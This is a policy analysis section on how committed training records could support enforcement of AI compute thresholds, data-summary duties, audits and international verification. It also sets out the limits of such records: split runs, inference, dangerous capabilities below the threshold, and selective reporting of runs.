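The AI Act is the clearest example of a law that a training record could help enforce. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a general-purpose model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train is subject to additional requirements, including risk assessment, tests for dangerous abilities, cybersecurity measures and incident reports. The article cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B. According to Peigné and colleagues, the United States had a similar threshold of 10²⁶ operations, also self-reported, until 2025.

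Developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines.

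The AI Office first used these powers on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information. One concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several others had signed it but Meta had not.

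A committed record would help most with the second set of requests. A developer could prove that a particular book is not in the committed dataset, or that a random sample of documents comes from the sources named in its summary, although the AI Office would still have to trust the developer's source labels. The record would be almost no help with security or with monitoring released models, and a developer cannot create one for a model it has already trained.

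Proving how much computation a run used would matter mainly for developers near the threshold, since those far above it have little reason to deny exceeding it. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations but uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ by training on a third more data. Ten input checks would detect the extra data about 94% of the time, if the developer's record contains the real inputs.

The proof would not show that 10²⁵ floating-point operations is the right threshold. Digital Magazin objects that an efficient model trained with less computation can acquire more dangerous abilities than an inefficient model just above the threshold.

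### Audits in the United States

The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which requires a cryptographic record of training. Illinois has an audit law. Under either the accord or the law, such a record would be useful if the auditor had to confirm what data or how much computing went into a model, but it would not help the auditor judge whether a company's safety procedures are adequate.

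The United Nations brief on verification describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. A developer could include h_commit in the notice, which would tie the later run to what it had announced.

### Pacing AI development and agreements between states

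Some proposals would limit how fast AI develops. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recounts that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware and so has a commercial interest in the subject, gives three examples of claims that governments might want to verify:

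- A group of chips only runs finished models and does not train new ones.
- A company is running a particular model that has passed certain tests.
- A training run follows agreed code and data.

A committed training record addresses the third claim, but the first two need other evidence, such as the taps and speed limits described earlier. Amodo is testing network taps and recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

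The United States and China have not agreed on anything that a training record could verify. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). None of these measures limits what either country may train.

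If they did agree on limits for data centres, they could not yet verify compliance. Harack and colleagues estimate that making this possible would take about five years of serious effort.

Peigné and colleagues argue that the tools must exist before negotiations begin, because past agreements on dangerous technologies depended on verification. They contrast the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which provide for inspections, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had no verification system since it took effect in 1975. But their example of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals suggests that some parts of verification can be added later. States began reporting their own figures in 1987 and added a procedure for non-compliance in 1992, while measurements of the atmosphere provided an independent check. AI training leaves no comparable trace in the air, so an agreement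 that began with self-reporting would have less independent evidence to check the reports against.

### What a limit on one run leaves out

A trainer can keep every promise and still produce a dangerous model. If the rule limits computing to 10²⁵ operations and the trainer uses 9 × 10²⁴ to build a model that is good at attacking computer systems, the auditor will correctly report that the run complied.

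Peigné and colleagues also suggest that, after the run, the trainer prove a result about the committed final weights, such as their score on a public test. A regulator could use such proofs to enforce a maximum score on a test of dangerous knowledge. But a model with a low score might still do much better after a little more training.

A total for one run also leaves out computation done before and after it. The European threshold counts operations over the whole training process, while the basic design covers only dense pre-training. A developer could train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, declare the run finished, and use the weights to start another run of the same size. Each run would be below the threshold of 10²⁵, but together they would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

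A regulator could close this gap by requiring each new run to start its running total at the previous run's final total. The trainer would prove that the new run's starting weights match the previous run's final weights. This would work for a chain of declared runs, but it would miss an undeclared run between them and the computation another model used to generate the training data.

The total also excludes inference. A company can get better results from the same weights by using more computing on each answer, or run thousands of copies of a model to do research. A rule meant to slow automated AI research would have to cover inference too, which a record of training does not include.

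### Checking scientific results

Liu and Sharma designed their system for a different purpose: to help researchers trust each other's published results. They point out that machine-learning conferences receive more papers than reviewers can check, with 60,000 submissions to ICLR in a single year. Readers can check a certificate from the system without repeating the run.

The main use of such an audit is to check whether a model was trained on questions from a test it later did well on. Researchers can also submit certified runs to a public leaderboard, which makes it easier to compare a new method with an older one trained on the same declared data.

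This is easier than enforcing a treaty, because many researchers are willing to publish their data and architecture, and few would spend millions of dollars forging a record. The measured slowdown of up to 19% may also be acceptable for a small experiment, although it could add up to $19 million to a $100 million run.

A certificate for one run can still mislead readers if they never learn about the others. A researcher could train 50 models with different random seeds and submit only the best one, with a valid certificate. To prevent this, a journal could require researchers to register every run before it starts and report all the results.
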